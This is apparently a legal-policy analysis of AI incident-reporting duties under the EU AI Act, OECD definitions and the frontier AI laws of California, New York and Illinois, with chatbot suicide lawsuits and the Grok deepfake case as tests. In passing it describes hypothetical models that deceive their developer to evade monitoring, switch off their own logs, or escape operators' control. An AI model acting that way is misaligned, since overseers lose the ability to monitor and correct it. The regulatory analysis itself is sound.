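Duplicate reporting was one of the biggest concerns among businesses, according to Taylor Wessing. For example, if an AI agent leaks the records of 50,000 hospital patients and wipes the only copy of their treatment histories, the hospital must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours under the GDPR. It must also send the cybersecurity authority an early warning within 24 hours under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services. The model's provider must report to the AI Office within two days of learning of the model's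 role if the lost records count as an irreversible disruption, or within five days if they don't but the leak is a serious cybersecurity breach. Once Article 73 applies, the company that built the agent may have to report to a fourth authority.

Each of these authorities defines an incident differently. NIS2 covers events that have caused or could cause severe disruption, while under the AI Act the disruption must have occurred and be irreversible. The same failure can therefore be reportable to one authority but not to another.

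The Act reduces duplicate reporting for some high-risk systems. Banks that already report computer failures under the EU's financial-sector rules need to file an additional AI Act report only for infringements of fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Article 55 has no similar exception. Overlapping rules may also help a model's provider learn of a failure, for example because a power company has already reported it under NIS2. Under the draft guidance, providers of high-risk systems are expected to act on such information.

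### The OECD's broader vocabulary

The OECD has a voluntary common framework for reporting AI incidents and a monitor that tracks them. The Commission aims to align its reporting with both where it can. The OECD's definitions, which the Commission quotes in its draft, divide events into three levels. A hazard is potentially harmful, an incident causes actual harm, and a serious incident causes harm much like that in Article 3(49). The Act requires reports only for serious incidents.

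| Invented event | AI Act | Code of Practice | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent shuts down a waterworks for an hour, with no lasting damage | Not a serious incident | No report | Incident |
| Thieves copy a model's weights but have not used them | Probably not a serious incident | Report within 5 days | Probably a hazard |
| A chatbot reveals one patient's records to a stranger | Serious incident on the literal wording, but not on the Commission's reading | Report within 15 days, if it is a serious incident | Incident, and serious only if the breach of rights is serious |
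| An engineer stops an agent just before it deletes a hospital's records | Not a serious incident | Near miss, no separate report | Hazard |

Two of the OECD's choices would fix problems in the EU's text. Its definition covers "one or more AI systems" and a series of events, so it can apply to the two trading agents and the fuel prices. It also covers harm from a system's development, not just its use or malfunction, so it would include a model that escaped during testing. On rights, the OECD goes further than the Act by naming labour and intellectual property rights, but it counts a violation as a serious incident only if the violation itself is serious. This requirement is close to what the Commission wants Article 3(49) to mean.

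The OECD's framework is useful because it lets authorities in different countries compare the incident reports they receive, though it creates no duty to report and no regulator enforces it. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, argues that incident reports show where earlier tests fell short, but that a reporting system produces useful signals only if it is compatible across borders. If the same model gave dangerous medical advice in Lyon and in Osaka, officials could spot the common fault sooner with reports that identified the model, the harm and the chain of events in the same way.

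Compatible forms won't make the numbers comparable, though. A country that collects reports of hazards will record far more events than the EU, even if its AI is no more dangerous. The AI Office could accept voluntary hazard reports in the OECD's format without a change to the Act.

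## Deaths and rights breaches linked to chatbots

The EU's definition of a serious incident probably covers a teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, as well as thousands of sexualised pictures of real children, though the text leaves questions open in each case. California's reporting duty for frontier models probably doesn't cover either.

### The lawsuits over deaths

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their claims include wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT, which their son first used for schoolwork, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him instructions. They also allege that OpenAI had software to block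 requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in its court filing that November, the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued that he had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT and that he misused the product, because the terms of use forbid asking for advice on self-harm. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the chat logs cited in the filing are sealed, so outsiders can't check either side's account against them.

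At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 12 cases in California's state courts, including Raine, proceed together. Only some are wrongful-death suits, although MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes all 12 that way. The motion to coordinate them discussed eight cases and counted five as wrongful-death claims, over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the trial judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

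One federal ruling bears on causation, although it is procedural. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Their estates sued OpenAI separately, each alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case because the mother's was already before a state court. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the chatbot caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his, but he did not decide either question.

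OpenAI has raised a broader defence in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and so can't be a defective one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts accept this, much of the product-liability litigation will fail regardless of what the chat logs contain.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. That may be easier to prove, since a court could find that OpenAI misled parents without deciding what caused any particular death.

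### One death under the EU's definition

Adam Raine died before the EU's reporting duty began in August 2025, so a later case fits the dates better. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, and his parents sued OpenAI in October. According to their account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he asked ChatGPT about Stoic philosophy in January, and over three months the conversations moved on to nihilism and suicide. On 30 March, 23 days before his death, he asked directly about ending his life. The test here assumes that these allegations are accurate. It also treats him as having lived in Belgium, to avoid the question of whether the EU duty covers deaths elsewhere.

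A serious incident doesn't have to involve a malfunction, because Article 3(49) defines it (circularly) as "an incident or malfunctioning". OpenAI could argue that the model worked as designed and answered a reader's questions about philosophy. The families often agree that it worked as designed, because their complaint is about the design. In many cases, though, there would also be a malfunction. OpenAI trains its models to steer suicidal users towards help, and in August 2025 it acknowledged that this training can become less reliable in long conversations. A model that stops following its training after three months with the same user can fairly be described as malfunctioning.

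Causation is harder to establish. In the EU, roughly 10 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If a chatbot had 50 million users there and they resembled the population, about 5,000 of them would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. So knowing that someone used ChatGPT before he died is almost no evidence that it contributed. The company has to look at what the model wrote. If the model discouraged a boy from confiding in his parents, or gave him practical help with suicide, that would be strong evidence. The family also alleges that ChatGPT helped him schedule an Instagram post to appear after his death. If so, the model missed an obvious warning, but the post probably did not contribute to his death.

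The word "indirectly" covers harm that comes about through the user's own decision, just as it covers harm through a doctor who relies on a misread scan in the Commission's example. It probably also covers harm through a third person's act, so both deaths in the Soelberg case could qualify. The model could still be a cause even if the person was already at high risk and might have died at some point anyway, because the draft guidance looks at the harm "in its concrete form", which here means a death on that day and in that way.

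OpenAI's defence in Raine that the use was "unforeseeable" would also matter, because the draft excludes unforeseeable misuse. But the defence is weak, because OpenAI has built safeguards for exactly these conversations.

### When the ten days start

On 30 March nobody had died, so there was nothing to report, even if OpenAI's software had flagged the conversation. After 22 April the company would have seen an account go inactive, as thousands do every day. The first reasonable grounds for suspicion would come from outside the company. The family says a police investigation identified the chatbot conversations as a contributing factor. If the police had asked OpenAI for the boy's records, or a newspaper had reported the finding, the Code's ten-day deadline should have started then, because signatories have agreed to monitor police and media reports.

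The reporting period would start with the lawsuit of 14 October at the latest, since OpenAI could check the complaint against its own logs within a day or two. Its report would then be due on 24 October, 185 days after the death. A company that waits for lawsuits could meet every deadline and still not tell the AI Office about a death for half a year.

Mathias's mother instead complains that ChatGPT had 23 days to warn her. A warning has to reach someone who can protect the user in time, whereas an incident report goes to an official afterwards and can help only later users. The EU's reporting rules contain no duty to warn a family. OpenAI is resisting such a duty in American lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada, arguing that courts should not hold it to the standard of a psychotherapist whose patient makes credible threats (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian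 Shooting Suits*).

### What the company could tell the AI Office

A first report can leave out most of the conversation. OpenAI could write, for example, that a 15-year-old user died on 22 April, that a named model version had discussed death with him since January, that he asked about suicide on 30 March, and how the model responded. It could leave out his name and quote nothing. The AI Office could demand extracts if it needed them.

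The GDPR does not cover dead people's data, though member states may have their own rules. It still protects living people the user who died wrote about, such as parents, friends or a teacher, and the company should redact those passages first. In Raine, OpenAI limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly and filed the logs under seal, which shows that it can describe a conversation in outline.

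A company's lawyers may worry more about lawsuits from the families than about privacy. If OpenAI reported a death, it would be telling the AI Office that its model was reasonably likely to have been involved while telling a Californian court that the model did not cause it. The two statements are compatible, and under the Code a report is not an admission. But the EU's confidentiality rules bind officials, and they might not stop an American judge from ordering the company to hand over its own copy. This gives lawyers a good reason to draft reports narrowly, and perhaps to decide in doubtful cases that the model's involvement was not reasonably likely.

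### Why California's frontier law would miss it

SB 53 treats a death as a reportable incident only in unusual circumstances, such as the theft of a model's weights, a loss of control over the model, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people in a single incident. A suicide after conversations with a commercially available chatbot fits none of these well. A lawyer could argue that a developer has lost control of a model that disregards its safety training, but then nearly every successful jailbreak that led to an injury would count. The deaths can't be added together to pass the 50-person threshold, because they happened in separate incidents.

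### Grok and the pictures of real people

Shortly before Christmas 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gained a button that let users edit any picture on X, his social network. Some used it to undress people without their consent, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample of pictures made over eleven days, so the true number could be somewhat lower or higher.

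Regulators reacted within days, mostly using laws about platforms. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a case against X in January under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Ireland's data-protection authority opened an inquiry under the GDPR in February.

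None of the three has announced a final decision. In its October update, Ofcom said it had finished gathering evidence and would decide whether X had complied. If it has reasonable grounds to think X did not comply, it must issue a provisional view and let the company respond before reaching a final decision. The Commission's case was still open in early December.

These laws concern how X runs its service. Ofcom looked at how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X decided on those reports. The EU also requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three risk reports assessed Grok, although X had built it into the network. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

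The AI Act's reporting duty applies to the model's developer, xAI. By signing the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, xAI accepted a 15-day deadline for reporting rights infringements. It knew of the problem by the start of January, when X, which belonged to the same group, published a statement threatening consequences for users who made illegal content with Grok. A report would therefore have been due by about the middle of the month.

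No such report is public, but one may exist, since the AI Office keeps these reports confidential. xAI could also have argued that a separate image generator made the pictures and that only its language model was large enough to count as a model with systemic risk. The Code's broad word "involvement" partly counters that argument, since the language model may have interpreted the users' requests.

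xAI announced technical restrictions in January, but in June Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). If xAI had reported the incident in January and it was still unresolved in June, the Code would have required about five updates by then, one every four weeks. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that the company, now called SpaceXAI, later added further restrictions for British users.

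### When many violations make one incident

Read literally, Article 3(49) could make a single sexualised picture of a real child a serious incident, because the picture probably infringes EU rules that protect the child's privacy and personal data. The Commission's narrower test requires large scale but sets no number. Grok made 23,000 pictures in eleven days, an average of about 2,100 a day, so it would have crossed almost any threshold on the first day.

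Slower cases are harder to classify. Suppose a chatbot reveals one stranger's medical record a week. After a year it has exposed 52 people, though no single exposure looked like a large-scale event. If each exposure has a different cause, the data-protection authority can deal with them as 52 small breaches. If they all come from the same flaw in how the model handles uploaded files, it makes more sense to treat them as one incident that has been growing for a year.

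A shared cause is therefore a better criterion than a total alone, because the AI Office can act on it and it matches the Code's root cause analysis. The deadline would start when the company had reasonable grounds to suspect the pattern. This would reward a company that never compares complaints, so the AI Office would have to treat ten similar complaints in one support queue as sufficient grounds, even if no employee had read them together.

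Scale is also a poor measure of how serious a violation is. One convincing abuse image of an identifiable child can do more harm than 10,000 leaked email addresses. If the Commission keeps its large-scale test, it should make an exception for violations this serious, so that a single case is enough. The health entry in Article 3(49) might already cover some of them, since the draft counts serious psychological illness, but the company would seldom know about the illness.

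### Does a regulator have to find a breach first?

Unlike a death, an "infringement of obligations" is a legal conclusion, so a company could say that it will report one once an authority has established it. This argument has some merit for some content. A court may take years to settle whether a crude picture of a politician is unlawful or protected satire, and a company's staff shouldn't have to decide that their employer broke the law.

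The 15-day deadline would make no sense if a company could wait for a regulator to find a breach before reporting it. Ofcom had made no finding nine months after it opened its case, and the Commission's case was still open after ten, so xAI's 15 days would not have begun. Article 73 of the Act also requires an authority that receives a report of a rights infringement by a high-risk system to pass it on to the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, which would be pointless if those bodies had to rule first. The same definition applies to frontier models, so a reasonable likelihood of a breach should be enough there too. Child abuse images easily meet that test, because there is little doubt that they are illegal.

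The EU has since banned AI systems that digitally undress people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that a new prohibition is the best answer when the Commission has yet to enforce the rules it already had. But the ban will make it harder for a company whose product makes such pictures to claim that it was unsure whether they were illegal.

### A rule written for one kind of harm

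California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis service. The law defines companion chatbots as systems that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, but probably covers ChatGPT, which people use for much more. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

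From 1 July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must describe their protocols and give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, without any personal information. That number will be hard to interpret. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. If each of those was a formal referral, his conversations would add over 100 to the annual total, and readers couldn't tell whether the referrals went to one person or 100, or whether anyone called. A rising total could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting distress, and a total of zero could mean that it never detected any.

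| What happens | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user dies by suicide, and a chatbot probably contributed | Report within 10 days of awareness | Probably no report | No report of the death |
| A chatbot refers a suicidal user to a crisis line, and the user recovers | No report | No report | Adds one to the annual total |
| A model makes thousands of sexualised images of real children | Report within 15 days of awareness | Probably no report | No report |

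SB 243 would work better if operators also had to report how many users showed signs of suicidal intent and what share of them received a referral. Independent reviewers could check a sample of the remaining conversations. Even then, the data would show how often a safeguard operated but little about what happened to the users.

### Broad or narrow reporting

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. No authority could read a report on each of them, and few of them would want one written. A duty to report every case a company knows about would also give it a reason to look less closely at its users' conversations, which would leave those who most need someone to notice them worse off.

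These are good arguments against reporting every worrying conversation, but they are much weaker against reporting deaths. There are few known cases. Bernard and Hendrix describe four new private suits and a dozen earlier ones from the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, which has brought many of the claims. Even if families, police and coroners raised ten times as many cases, the AI Office would receive about 160 reports, which a small team could read in a month.

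Most of the reports would be uncertain about causation, and drug safety reporting offers a way to handle that. A drug company doesn't have to prove that its medicine caused a side effect before reporting it. It needs an identifiable patient, someone who reported the problem, a suspected drug and a reaction. The equivalent for chatbots could be a death, a person outside the company who links it to the model, and a relevant conversation in the company's logs. This would exclude the thousands of users who die by suicide each year with nothing to connect their deaths to a chatbot, and the company wouldn't have to determine causation within ten days.

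Reports that are uncertain individually can still be informative together. If one model version accounted for 30% of a company's conversations but 60% of its reported deaths, the AI Office would have a reason to ask for that version's test results on long conversations, probably years before the Californian courts finish with the first cases. The disparity would not prove that the version is more dangerous. Lonely people may prefer it, and publicity also distorts the numbers, because parents who have read about Adam Raine are more likely to search their child's phone.

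## California, New York and Illinois

Most of what California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves out is excluded by its definitions. The law, in force since January 2026, lists four kinds of critical safety incident, two of which depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have since passed laws modelled on California's but with much shorter deadlines. Illinois will also require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year.

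### Four kinds of incident

In the statute, which AGORA reproduces in full, a critical safety incident is any of these:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- the developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
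- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

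The requirement about the model's conduct excludes some very large accidents. If hospitals used a frontier model to calculate drug doses and a fault in it killed 60 patients, the developer would probably not have to report this to California, because nobody was building a weapon, the model did not escape anyone's control, and a dosing error is not murder or assault. A signatory of the EU's Code would have ten days to report the first death. An autonomous cyberattack that destroyed $900 million of equipment and hurt nobody would also fall short of California's requirements, because the damage threshold is $1 billion, excluding lost share value.

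Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without injury or damage, so it is the closest SB 53 comes to a rule on near misses. The incident must involve deception. Sorrel, the hypothetical invoice-paying model that switches off its own log because logging slows it down, isn't trying to deceive anyone, so it might not qualify even if it were large enough to count as a frontier model. The behaviour must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

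The Legislature narrowed this list in the final round of amendments by limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A slightly wider definition remains in SB 53's whistleblower provisions, where a theft of model weights that leads only to property damage also counts. That definition only helps determine which employees the law protects and doesn't require companies to report incidents.

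### Fifteen days, in confidence

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

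The form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires updates every four weeks and a root cause analysis.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General and Cal OES may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering trade secrets and security. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If a handful of companies file only two reports in a year, any description detailed enough to be useful would probably let readers identify the companies from news coverage.

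Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This matters because a company may use a model for months to write code or run experiments before customers see it.

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but the civil penalty for failing to do so applies only to large ones, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be 3%, or 600 times as much. A company that broke several rules could face several penalties, but it would take hundreds of violations to reach the EU maximum.

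### Outside testers: disclose, not hire

SB 53 mentions outside testers twice. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it approaches "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how much third-party evaluators were involved. It can publish this summary in a system card.

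Neither provision requires the developer to use outside testers. If none tested the model, the developer can say so and release it. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Amendments at that stage would also have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model in an emergency. The enacted law contains neither requirement.

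A developer can still bind itself, because failing to follow its own framework is a violation. Suppose Larkspur's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model for at least four weeks. If Larkspur gives them one week and then releases Finch 3, California can seek a penalty. A competitor whose framework promises only to "consider external input where useful" could release a model without any outside testing, so the law gives companies a reason to make vague promises.

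Larkspur could also weaken its promise before releasing the model. A developer has 30 days after materially modifying its framework to publish the new version and explain the change, so Larkspur might release the model the day after the change and publish the weaker framework four weeks later. The report published with the model would still have to describe how far outsiders were involved, so an attentive reader might notice that it didn't match the published framework. A better rule would require a developer to publish a weaker framework before relying on it.

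The definition of deployment excludes giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it, so a developer can let outsiders test an unfinished model without first publishing a report on it.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Audits are not compulsory, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests they are. SB 813 expressly provides that no developer has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit as a condition of operating in California (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

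SB 813 creates a state credential for AI auditors. An auditor can apply to become an "independent verification organization" (IVO) by showing expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the measurements used to assess them. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, with help from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons such as a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

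An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. SB 813 also requires the agency to consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgement, but it does not limit the share of income that may come from one client. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

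From January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone, credentialed or not, from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without being on a state register. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether Larkspur followed its SB 53 framework would probably qualify, but attacking Finch 3 for a month to see what it can do probably would not. A red team may therefore not have to register unless it also offers an opinion on the company's compliance.

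Registered auditors may not check their own earlier work, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, which may lead to removal from the register.

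The rule on auditors changing jobs became weaker before enactment. Earlier versions barred auditors from working for an audited company for 12 months after finishing the audit, according to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The digest of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. Under that rule, an auditor could approve a company's safety controls and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ended.

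Companies may still buy an audit because it could help them in court. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The audit could also help the plaintiff if it identified a fault that the company then ignored.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The changes brought it closer to SB 53. One change was to identify large developers by revenue instead of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

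New York's amended law uses California's term, "critical safety incident", and aligns several key definitions with California's. The report must contain the same four items as in California, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. New York allows 72 hours for reporting, compared with 15 days in California.

Reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The law firm Davis Polk notes that both this office and the Attorney General can enforce parts of the Act against large developers. A financial regulator is used to receiving urgent reports from companies and asking further questions, but it has much less experience judging whether a model deceived its developer.

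### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, after the Illinois House passed it unanimously. OpenAI endorsed it, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* quotes the company as calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely tracks those of California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins.

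In Illinois, a developer must report a critical safety incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours. If death or serious injury is imminent, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, as in California. The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). California gives developers 15 days from when they discover the incident.

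The deadlines' different wording could matter more than their different lengths. Suppose that on 5 April 2027 Larkspur finds strong evidence in its logs that an agent built on Finch 3 escaped its operators' control at a chemical plant and injured a worker. Its engineers confirm this on 15 April. In Illinois, the report would be due by 8 April. In California, Larkspur could argue that it discovered the incident only on 15 April and had until 30 April to report it. But a company would be foolish to tell one state about an injury and wait three more weeks to tell another, so from 2027 companies will probably report to all three states by the shortest deadline.

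The larger novelty is that a large developer must have an independent third party audit its compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This presumably rules out holdings such as shares, not the auditor's fee. It is less clear how the rule applies to a firm like Accenture, which has a wider business partnership with the developer it evaluates.

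Law firms disagree about what the auditor must examine. Cooley and Latham & Watkins describe an audit of compliance with the Act, while Crowell & Moring describe an audit of the model's risks and the measures against them. If the first description is right, an auditor could approve a developer that kept modest promises, even if no outsider had done adversarial testing on the model. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which doesn't settle the question. No generally accepted standard for auditing frontier models exists yet, so the early auditors will do much to define the duty.

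The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report. The attorney general and the emergency agency can request the full report. Readers will usually see the auditor's conclusion without most of the evidence for it, as they already do with many voluntary evaluations.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
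| What developers report | Critical safety incidents, most of which require injury or a catastrophe | Critical safety incidents; key definitions aligned with California's | Critical safety incidents, in a law that largely tracks California's |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
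| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, for large developers |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations and, as worded, apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use. Illinois can penalize developers for failing to get the audit as well as for failing to report, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

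California's SB 53 already requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for whistleblowers, monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries for directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mistakenly presents Illinois as going beyond California by requiring these measures. The firm also finds no whistleblower provisions in New York's law. Mondaq's article on Illinois attributes such provisions to all three states, but only in a general list, so the table follows Davis Wright Tremaine on New York.

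### Judging SB 53 after a year

Outsiders cannot yet judge whether developers report what they should, because the reports are confidential and Cal OES has not had to publish a summary. Outsiders can read the published frameworks and system cards, but developers may redact these to protect such things as trade secrets or security.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained about OpenAI's release of Astra, but only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. To win, the Attorney General would have to prove that the developer failed to publish or send a required document, made a materially false or misleading statement, failed to report an incident, or broke its own framework. Outside complaints are most likely to allege a broken framework, since anyone can compare a published promise with a published system card. A vaguely worded promise would make the case harder to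 prove, and a false statement is not a violation if it was reasonable and made in good faith.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the design in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that acting early may entrench bad rules, while acting late may leave people exposed to serious harm, and that SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. Companies, which have most of the expertise, choose how to manage the risks and disclose their reasons, and public bodies check their claims. Some of the people behind the report have moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

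Checking is the weaker half of this design because Cal OES can receive and review reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model, inspect a company's logs or demand further documents. The European Commission can do all three. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that the law should be developed further, and that California needs better evaluators and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

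The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, makes a similar argument. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute. But a duty to report that a model broke into another company's computers would make as much sense in 2030 as it does now, so the pace of change does little to justify a narrow definition of an incident.

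California may widen the definition. In August 2026, OpenAI called on the state to broaden the law, and Newsom ordered a review on 18 September. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that the review was to consider adding loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" to the definition. The order also brought some deadlines in the two auditor laws forward by about a year, according to Mondaq, and raised the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier companies.

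Newsom's four expert advisers, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, reported on 18 November. They recommended compulsory independent testing to state-set baseline standards during training, development and deployment. They also want wider incident reporting and state powers to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

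Their proposals would turn SB 53 from a disclosure law into something closer to the EU's system. They would also require enough qualified evaluators to be available for months, because the testing duty covers every stage of training. Public opinion probably favours at least the testing requirement. In a Carnegie survey in the spring, about three in four Californians said government should require tests of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The proposals are only recommendations, and the Legislature would have to pass a bill to impose the new testing duties.

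### Washington and the states

Congress could pre-empt much of this by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. A president normally can't do that by executive order. The December 2025 order against state AI laws had not displaced the states' frontier rules by June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026).

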